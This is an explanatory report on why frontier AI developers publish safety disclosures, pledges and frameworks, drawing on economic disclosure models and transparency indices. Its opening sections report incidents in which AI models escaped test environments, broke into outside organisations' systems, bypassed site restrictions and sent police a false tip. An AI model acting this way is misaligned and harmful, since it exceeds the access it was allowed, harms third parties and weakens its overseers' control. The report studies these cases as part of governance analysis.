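# What Drives Frontier AI Developers to Publish Safety Measures and Commitments

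## What AI developers publish and promise, and what might drive it

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Especially since 2023, they have published more and more about the dangers of their own products, including test results, policies on when they would hold a model back, accounts of failures, and promises to governments. No law required most of this when the practice began, and some of it is embarrassing to the companies. Why they publish it anyway is an open question, and the answer affects how far outsiders can rely on what they publish.

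### Disclosures, commitments and safety measures

A disclosure is information that a company makes public about a model, its risks or the company's safety practice. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that during tests and internal use, Claude had run commands on outside servers, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, and in one case a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

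A safety measure is a change in what the company or its product does. For example, Anthropic responded to the same cases by extending a cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations (the tests it runs on its own models), according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

A commitment is a public promise about future conduct. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'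 Safety Accord*.

Safety disclosures, promises and actions need to be distinguished, because a company can report a danger and change nothing, or tighten a safeguard and tell nobody. A promise demands little of a company at first, though it may have consequences later. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary on the September accord, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break their public commitments. Even so, a study that finds more promises after a scandal has not yet shown that safety improved.

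### The documents

The most familiar document is the system card, which a developer issues with a model to report the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Researchers usually test a model by giving it questions or scenarios. Some tests measure what it can do in fields such as hacking or biology, while others check for bad behaviour such as lying, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

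A safety framework is a more general document in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one calls for, ideally before any of its models has the capability. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026; the first version dates from September 2023. Companies revise these policies often, and they can weaken them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of experts grade the developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approach a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

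Risk reports are newer than system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the company's first under the third version of its policy. While a system card covers one model at release, the risk report covers all of the company's activities, including models that only its own staff use, and assesses safeguards as well as capabilities. It ends by rating each of four threats. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and the risk that they would help experts create novel chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

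By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) from very low to low. The August report also disclosed that, for eleven months, the company's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

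Developers also publish reports of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and it broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

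### The White House and Seoul pledges

Before the accord of September 2026 there were two large collective pledges, and researchers have used both as yardsticks for what companies later did. Seven companies made the earlier one at the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

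1. to have insiders and outsiders attack the models in search of flaws ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks;
2. to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks;
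6. to report publicly on what models can do, where they fall short and what uses suit them;
7. to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The sixth commitment, on disclosure, was to publish a report for every significant new model, including the results of safety tests. For tests of dangerous capabilities, companies had to publish only as much as was "responsible to publicly disclose", which they would judge themselves. Where the text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and the other models on the market at the time. The companies intended the pledge to lapse once regulation covered substantially the same issues. That September, the White House (2023) announced that eight more companies had joined.

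The second pledge came out of an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including most of the White House group, xAI, the French company Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they affirmed all eight items of the White House list in shortened form. They also made a more demanding promise, that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and say what it would do on reaching one. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

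The Seoul pledge is a strong promise, but it leaves companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. It is therefore debatable whether the later retreat from pausing unilaterally broke the pledge or was permitted by one of its clauses.

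Legislators in California and the European Union have since made part of this compulsory. Even so, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism that operates in practice for the most capable systems. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University reviewed the signatories' own accounts of the first year of their pledges for MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), and found it unclear whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the pledges.

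### The candidate drivers

Bommasani's doubt applies to every explanation of why developers publish. Saying that something drove a company to publish assumes that the company would have published less without it.

One hypothesis is that companies publish because of scrutiny from outsiders who can harm them, namely journalists, campaigners, courts, regulators and investors. A company would then publish when these outsiders are watching and silence would hurt it more than candour. Press attention, the amount of news coverage a company or issue receives in a period, is the easiest part of scrutiny for researchers to count. But outsiders can press only on what they know about. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, reported in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. They argued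 that the companies hold a great deal of non-public information about risk, have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and have no obligation to share what they know with civil society.

The rival hypothesis is that companies respond to measured risk, meaning evidence of danger. In that case, disclosures and safeguards should follow the evidence even when nobody outside the company is paying attention. Capability tests and incidents need separate treatment because a model can do alarmingly well on a hacking test without hurting anyone, and a chatbot with unremarkable capabilities can be the subject of a wrongful-death lawsuit.

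Both kinds of evidence also depend on someone looking, and looking well. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to make sure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. As for incidents, the earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July happened in April. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

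Governments and competitors may matter more than either. Officials can legislate, or they can ask for voluntary commitments while legislation remains possible, and a company may then promise something in the hope of avoiding legislation. *AI Leaders Commit To White House Supported Guidelines*, written by a Morrison Foerster lawyer and published on Mondaq within months of the White House pledge, suggested that the pledge might shape future regulation or perhaps forestall it. Competitors can encourage safety measures and commitments or discourage them. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to search their own records. But some companies cite competition as their reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

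Developers may also publish safety measures and commitments because their leaders believe in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists informing the world about AI among the benefits of the company's existence. Sacrifices are better evidence of conviction than statements, and the Future of Life Institute notes in its index that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the index also reports a gap between reassuring talk and commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Conviction probably explains why some companies publish more than others better than it explains when a given company publishes, since beliefs rarely change from month to month.

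Sceptics see talk of danger as marketing, because a developer that warns its model could break into any computer is also advertising how capable the model is. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy complained to MIT Technology Review in 2024 that many of the companies were pushing unsubstantiated claims about their products, such as that they can exceed human intelligence. Marketing plausibly explains some warnings about future models, but it doesn't explain the August report well, since admitting that bioweapon filters were left off does not help sell a model. Even an awkward disclosure can contain some salesmanship, though. In its July incident report, Anthropic listed the ways its case differed from OpenAI's, and most of them favoured Anthropic.

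### Claude Mythos Preview

One release from the spring of 2026 shows how hard these drivers are to separate. On 26 March Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described a new model, Claude Mythos, which the company believed posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and called it "a step change". On 7 April Anthropic published a risk document, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and that month it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and that leaders in finance, technology and government were alarmed.

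Anthropic had drafted its warning before Fortune saw it. Someone who only counted news stories could miss this and credit the press, because a disclosure and a safety measure followed the press attention within two weeks. The jump in capability looks like a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, because it gave reporters a story and gave the company a reason to hold the model back. Even so, Anthropic could foresee how governments and newspapers would react to such a model, and may have restricted it partly for that reason. The leak may also have changed the timing or wording of what followed. A marketing motive would also fit, since the company's most dangerous model was also its best.

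### Why the answer matters

Outsiders should interpret a company's silence about a risk according to what drives the company to publish. If developers publish in response to measured risk, silence is mildly reassuring, and better tests should lead them to disclose more. If they publish in response to governments, they will leave out whatever officials have not thought to ask about. Press attention is the worrying driver, because a company that responds mainly to coverage will explain itself on the subjects reporters already follow and has little reason to raise others. It may also disclose selectively, reporting the less damaging facts and leaving out the more damaging ones. Risks that nobody reports on would then stay hidden, however serious they were. When Anthropic looked for the organisations that Claude had broken into, neither of the first two it reached had noticed anything, so no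 reporter could have heard about the break-ins from them.

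## Economic models of why a company discloses

In the simplest economic models of disclosure, a company cannot hide bad news by staying silent, because outsiders take silence as a bad sign. Most later work explains why real companies can still withhold bad news. The models come from finance, accounting and environmental economics, and were not designed for AI. They are useful here because they replace the vague idea that scrutiny or danger "drives" disclosure with specific claims about which companies publish and which stay silent.

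### The unravelling result

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Vagueness earns the seller nothing, so the seller discloses the true number.

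Economists call it unravelling when disclosure by some gives others a reason to disclose. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of the remaining students falls to 2.45, giving the next group a reason to do the same. This continues until everyone above 2.0 has revealed their grades.

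Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who may conceal data about a product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

On this argument, a developer whose model showed little risk in a test of dangerous capabilities would publish the result so that nobody confused it with a developer whose model showed high risk. The next-best developer would publish for the same reason, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain. Companies would do this without legal requirements, public campaigns or moral motives. This is the purest case of the measured-risk hypothesis, because what companies publish would follow the evidence exactly.

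The prediction of full disclosure assumes that disclosure costs the company nothing, that outsiders can check what it publishes, and that they know it has the information. Developers do withhold some results, which the White House and Seoul pledges both allow, so at least one of these conditions must fail in practice.

The result is also weaker if the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. In that case, Milgrom finds an equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) where the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the weakest one reported. Readers of a system card's summary who don't assume this will think the model safer than it is.

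### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), presents the model with a manager who wants outsiders to value the company as highly as possible. In a simple case, let v be the safety quality of a developer's model, spread evenly between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). Only the developer knows v. Publishing proof of v costs c, in the same units as v.

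1. A company that publishes ends up with v − c.
2. A company that stays silent gets whatever value outsiders place on silence, which is the same for every silent company. Publishing pays more the higher v is, so there is a threshold x above which companies publish and below which they don't.
3. Outsiders understand this. They value a silent company at the average of everything between 0 and x, which is x/2.
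4. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so x − c = x/2, and therefore x = 2c.

In this example, companies' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing costs a company c. If c is 0.2, companies worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and outsiders value each of them at 0.2, the average for that group. A company worth 0.3 is therefore undervalued, but it stays silent because publishing would leave it with only 0.1. If c reaches 0.5, no company publishes.

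*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes risks that AI developers take when they publish information about models used inside their own companies, for instance on AI research. Figures on how a developer divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy to competitors. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. Admitting that models work with little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny.

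Jiang concludes that companies generally disclose less when disclosure costs them more, which is why empirical researchers look for a link between competition and nondisclosure. Developers in a closer race should therefore publish less about anything a rival could use.

Smith records the common criticism that the disclosure cost in this model does not depend on what the company has to report. For dangerous capabilities, it surely does. Publishing a finding that an AI model gives no useful help with a pathogen carries little risk, while a detailed account of the help it does give could itself be dangerous. Companies would then have the least incentive to publish the most alarming results, because those results make the company look worse and have a higher disclosure cost.

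In the model, press attention makes outsiders' opinion worth more to the company. If attention multiplies that worth by w, the condition at the threshold becomes wx − c = wx/2, so x = 2c/w. With c = 0.2, doubling w from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. More attention therefore leads to more disclosure, though hostile coverage of what the company publishes could offset this by raising c.

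### When outsiders doubt that the company has evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. One answer, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988, is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company is hiding something or has nothing to report.

In this version, v is still spread evenly between 0 and 1 and publishing is free again. Outsiders assign probability p to the company having evidence about v. A company without evidence has to stay silent and cannot prove that it has none.

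1. A silent company may have no evidence. The chance of this is 1 − p, and such companies have an average v of 1/2.
2. Or it may have evidence that v lies below the threshold x. The chance of this is px, and such companies average x/2.
3. The average value of a silent company is therefore [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] divided by [(1 − p) + px].
4. At the threshold, publishing and silence pay the same, so x equals that average. Multiplying out gives px²/2 + (1 − p)x − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

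At p = 0.5 the equation reduces to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, which gives a threshold of about 0.41. At p = 0.9 it becomes 9x² + 2x − 1 = 0, and the threshold falls to about 0.24. The same algebra gives the share of silent companies that are hiding something.

| Belief that the company has evidence (p) | Threshold for publishing (x) | Silent companies that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
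| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

As outsiders become more confident that the company has evidence, the company stays silent less often, and outsiders take its silence as a stronger sign that the evidence is bad. When they are certain it has evidence (p = 1), the disclosure threshold falls to zero and unravelling returns, so the company discloses even unfavourable evidence.

Frontier AI developers say in their safety frameworks and system cards that they test for dangerous capabilities, so p is close to 1 for those tests. If a new system card omits a test that earlier ones included, outsiders have little reason to think the developer doesn't know the result. Smith similarly argues that, for companies in general, costs are the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information. A developer with a bad result therefore has a good reason to cite security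 or commercial secrecy, because outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from a developer with a real secret to protect. A promise to run tests also has some effect in this model, even without a promise to publish the results, because it raises p.

For other matters p is low, because outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, let alone what it has done. Nobody outside Anthropic had reason to think that it held evidence of Claude's break-ins, and the company searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Jiang, Dye's model implies that bad news from another source, such as an industry peer, makes a company more likely to disclose its own. Anthropic's case fits imperfectly, because in Dye's model a company has evidence by chance, whereas Anthropic went looking for it.

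Outsiders can also raise p without learning the result of any test. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) models investors who sometimes find out whether a company has received information. The company's threshold for publishing falls steadily as investors become more likely to find out. A reporter or former employee who reveals only that a test took place could therefore push a developer to publish the result.

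In Verrecchia's and Dye's models, greater danger increases disclosure only by changing what outsiders believe the company knows or what publishing costs. Suppose everyone learns that the new generation of models is uniformly more dangerous, so that v now runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Outsiders lower their estimate of silent companies by the same 0.5, the threshold falls equally, and the share of companies that publish stays the same. Smith proves the equivalent for Dye's model when v follows a normal distribution. If only one company's results get worse and outsiders don't know it, that company may fall below the threshold and stop publishing.

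Franke and Simons (2023) extend Dye's model with a rule that companies below a set value must disclose, though enforcement is uncertain. Low-value companies then disclose because of the rule, high-value companies disclose voluntarily, and those in the middle stay silent. Because disclosure law for AI is still new, a similar gap among AI developers would not be surprising.

### Legitimacy theory

Like the models so far, signalling theory implies that good performers disclose more. In this theory, a good company does something that a bad one could not afford to copy, such as offering a longer warranty. Many accounting scholars instead expect poor performers to disclose more. According to legitimacy theory, a company depends on public acceptance and discloses to repair its standing when something has damaged it, and poor performers have more to repair.

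Studies of American companies' environmental reporting, reviewed in *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011), support both sides. Patten (2002) and Cho and Patten (2007) found more environmental disclosure from companies with higher toxic emissions relative to their sales. Clarkson and colleagues (2008), who also used toxic emissions, found more disclosure from cleaner companies.

Some of the best evidence for legitimacy theory comes from studies of accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports (Patten 1992). Companies other than Exxon also wrote more, even though they had no spill of their own to explain. Deegan and colleagues (2000) found the same pattern across an industry after each of five environmental incidents. These studies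 measure how much companies wrote, which is a poor guide to how candid they were.

Under legitimacy theory, a company can also change what it says without changing what it does. Sociologists call this decoupling, and *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) traces the idea to Meyer and Rowan (1977), who described organisations whose formal structures differ from their practices. If the theory holds for AI, the developer with the most damaged reputation may publish the most safety material, so ranking developers by how much they publish could put them in the wrong order.

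### When exposure deters disclosure

Lyon and Maxwell tried to reconcile the conflicting findings with a model of greenwash, which they define as selective disclosure about a company's environmental or social performance. They cite a voluntary US programme that let electric utilities report on individual projects instead of the whole company. From 1995 to 2003, participants reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the programme cut theirs. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, describe the same practice among companies under pressure to report, which disclose relatively benign impacts and so appear transparent.

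In the model, a company has two activities, which for an AI developer could be two tests, one on biology and one on hacking. A reassuring result adds 1 to the company's value and an alarming one adds nothing. Each result is reassuring with probability r, which outsiders know. By the time the company reports, it has learned each result with probability θ. It can withhold results but cannot lie about them.

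If the company publishes one good result and nothing about the other test, an activist investigates. The activist may find a hidden bad result and punish the company, for example through a boycott or media campaign. The company considers the expected penalty, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage. The activist punishes hypocrisy rather than danger, so a company that publishes nothing avoids punishment however bad its results are.

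In this example, two companies each know they have one good result and one bad one, and θ is 0.5. One company had even odds on each test (r = 0.5), while outsiders expect the other to do well (r = 0.9).

With an expected penalty of 0.1, both companies publish only the good result. Outsiders think a company may not know the other result, so they value the even-odds company at 1.33, more than the 1 it would get by publishing both results. With an expected penalty of 0.6, the even-odds company publishes both results. The company with the better reputation publishes neither, because outsiders value it at about 1.55 when it stays silent and publishing both would bring only 1.

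Lyon and Maxwell prove the general version, in which a higher expected penalty always reduces greenwash, but its effect on openness depends on what outsiders expect of the company. Companies that outsiders expect to fail become more open, since they gain a lot from announcing a success and lose little by admitting a failure. Companies that outsiders expect to succeed, but that may not know their own results, "clam up". Once the penalty is high enough to end greenwash altogether, a company with mixed results stays silent if r is above 1/(2 − θ) and publishes everything if r is below it. This threshold is 0.67 when θ is 0.5 and 0.91 when θ is 0.9.

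Campaigners who attack AI developers for hypocrisy might therefore lead those with poor safety reputations to disclose more and those with good ones to disclose less. This also helps explain why studies of performance and disclosure conflict. Cleaner companies more often have only good news, which they publish, but they are quicker to go silent when their news is mixed. The relationship between performance and disclosure need not be consistent, so a study that leaves out activist pressure may find a positive or a negative one.

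Lyon and Maxwell find some support for their model in a study by Reid and Toffel (2009) of the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which investors press companies to report their emissions. Shareholder resolutions prompted disclosure more often in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, than elsewhere. Legitimacy theory would predict much the same, so this result does not favor the model over that theory. The activist is the least realistic part of the model because it follows a fixed rule and never chooses its targets.

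A company can raise θ by installing a system for measuring its environmental impact, which makes it harder to plead ignorance. As θ approaches 1, companies with mixed results move towards full disclosure. But in the model the company gains nothing from such a system, and a manager with bad news would rather not have one. Delmas (2000) found that many US firms declined to adopt a well-known environmental management standard because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. An AI developer could likewise prefer not to run a test or search its logs. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that public policy may have to encourage measurement, which would also make activists' threats more likely to lead companies to disclose than to stay silent.

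### Where the assumptions fit AI developers badly

All of these models except legitimacy theory assume that companies tell the truth, because outsiders can check. Grossman notes that this holds only for claims specific enough to verify. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague. A developer's published test score is like the diamond's weight if outsiders can rerun the test on a released model. Anthropic's rating of the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" is more like the doctor's claim. Charnock and colleagues do report an outside check, in which David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But such a check needs the company's cooperation, which an audit in Lyon and Maxwell's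 model does not.

When buyers cannot verify a product's quality, Grossman's remedy is a warranty against something they can observe, such as a breakdown. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm, but this would reassure few people about a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

Research on "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, shows what can happen when claims are hard to check. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI lets companies produce sophisticated descriptions of AI capability at almost no cost, whether or not the capability exists, so investors can no longer use them to tell real competence from invented. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* cites evidence from Liu and Li (2026) that such symbolic disclosure helps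 companies get bank loans. But *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) predicts a severe loss of trust when the exaggeration is discovered. These papers concern claims about technology rather than safety, but safety claims about models that only a developer's own staff can use are at least as hard to check.

The assumption of a single audience fits even worse. In the simple models, everyone agrees on which news is good, but a leap in an AI model's hacking ability may please investors, alarm regulators and show rivals what is possible. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which another party can take an action that harms the company, and is more likely to do so when the company's news is better. In some equilibria, the company discloses only moderate values. A developer in that position would publish enough about its capabilities to impress customers and leave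 out whatever might provoke a government.

A developer with several audiences can also disclose different information to each. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive details with regulators and trusted auditors. This reduces the drawbacks of disclosure, but the public may see nothing even when a regulator has received a full report.

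Finally, the threshold models assume managers care only about what outsiders think of the company today. Smith reports that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) tested such models on companies' earnings forecasts and found that they could not explain how often managers announce bad news. Managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit for disclosing late. Either motive could explain Anthropic's admission about its bioweapon filters, but the admission need not contradict the models. At p = 0.9 in Dye's model, every company between 0.24 and 0.5 publishes a worse-than-average result because silence would look worse.

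### What each theory predicts

Most of the theories are consistent with outside attention increasing disclosure, so finding that effect does not distinguish between them. They differ more on which companies respond to attention and on whether danger affects disclosure without it. In the table, a rise in capability counts as a rise in danger.

| Theory | Attention rises | Capability rises | Harm rises |
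|---|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | No change, because companies already publish what they know | Companies publish the new results, however alarming | Companies publish the harm |
| Costly disclosure | More if outsiders' opinion matters more to the company; less if coverage makes publishing costlier | Less where details would help rivals or attackers | Little change if everyone's record worsens; less from a company whose own record worsens unseen |
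| Doubt about evidence | More, once outsiders learn what the company has tested | Little change if outsiders already know of the rise; less from a company that alone knows its results are worse | More if the harm shows that the company must have evidence |
| Legitimacy | More, mainly from companies with poor standing | Little change until the public objects | More across the industry, including from companies with no part in the harm |
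| Threat of exposure | Less selective disclosure; companies with poor reputations open up and those with good ones may go silent | More openness about mixed results, if outsiders come to expect bad ones | As for attention, if the harm brings closer scrutiny |

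## How studies score disclosures and commitments

Testing these predictions requires a measure of how much each company discloses. Researchers usually make one by writing a list of questions, searching a company's documents for answers and awarding points. Four such scoring systems cover AI developers' general openness, White House pledges, safety frameworks and overall safety practice, and they differ in which companies score well.

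### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many uses. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that build such models on how much they make public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the third edition works:

1. The researchers write 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover its use after release.
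2. They ask companies to answer the questions in a report. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed. For six others they wrote the report themselves from public documents, with some help from an AI agent.
3. Two researchers separately mark each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest through discussion.
4. Each company sees its marks and can correct or add to its answers. On average this stage raised a company's score by 9.7 points.
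5. The points add up to a score out of 100.

Every indicator counts equally, so a company gains as much by naming its supplier of computing power as by publishing tests of its model's risks. It can also earn a point by saying that it lacks some information and naming the business partner that has it. A high score therefore means that a company answers many questions, but not necessarily that it is candid about danger.

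The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 between the last two editions, and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Much of this movement comes from changes in method, so the scores by themselves don't show that the industry opened up and then closed again.

In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and companies used them to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If every one of those indicators earned a point, the 2024 average would have been about 41 without them, close to the 2023 figure. The reports were public, so the new disclosures were real. But they show what companies will disclose when researchers ask, and some were easy to make, such as several companies' clarification that they used no human labour to create training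 data.

The fall in 2025 partly reflects which companies the researchers scored. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Nine companies returned from 2024, and Wan and colleagues give enough figures to compare the two years for eight of them. The average for those eight fell 6 points, from 53 to 47, while the overall average fell 17. Without Mistral, the average of the other seven barely changed, because large gains at IBM and at Writer, which sells AI to businesses, nearly offset the losses at the remaining five.

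The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for after the initial training. A company that published the same information as before could therefore lose points.

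Finally, fewer companies wrote their own reports, and the reports that the researchers wrote scored about half as much. Some of that gap must come from secretive companies declining to take part. Wan and colleagues checked this using six indicators that depend on information that is public by nature, such as terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than two to one, so writing its own report probably raises a company's score by itself.

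Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one. It is therefore unclear how much of its 37-point fall reflects greater secrecy about a comparable product. Meta's 29-point fall is harder to attribute to such changes, because Meta wrote its own report in both years. It published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and no longer disclosed which behaviours the model should avoid. Stricter questions may account for some of Meta's fall, but IBM gained 31 points on the same questions.

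The clearest evidence of a retreat is a company withholding a fact it disclosed the year before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) extends this kind of comparison by applying 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 entries from 17 model families, using documents available by late August 2026. It covers only the initial training of each model, but it applies the same indicators to successive releases, so changes in the indicators don't distort the comparison.

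### Choice or incentives?

Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's openness mostly reflects how much it prioritizes openness, and that industry-wide pressures matter less. They argue that companies under the same pressures should behave alike, but these companies do not. For openness about training data, computing power and other inputs, IBM earned all 34 points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

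This is good evidence against the claim that lawsuits or competition make such disclosure impossible. It is weaker evidence that incentives matter little, because these companies face different incentives. The four that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on the model's risks and may want assurances about them. IBM advertises its models on these grounds, so its score of 95 may be partly a sales strategy. But Amazon also sells its models to businesses, and it scored only 39.

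Companies also differ in how much they could lose by revealing their methods. IBM put the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, and a company spending far more to stay ahead has more to lose. The developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about how much they use. Google told the researchers that exact figures could help competitors work out its approach, which is the reasoning behind the costly-disclosure model.

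Comparing companies in similar positions is a fairer test. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a chatbot and access to their models, and they received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. If their 35 and 46 points had been spread at random across the indicators, they would have matched on about 51. Some of the extra agreement arises because some indicators are easy for everyone and others are hard. But the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, also scored close together, between 31 and 46, while the other eight ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared incentive, since large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one. That explanation is in some tension with their conclusion that choice outweighs incentives.

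Changes over time also count against the idea that openness reflects lasting convictions. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, then last and second to last in 2025. Their leaders may have changed their minds, or their businesses may have changed, but the scores are not enough to determine which.

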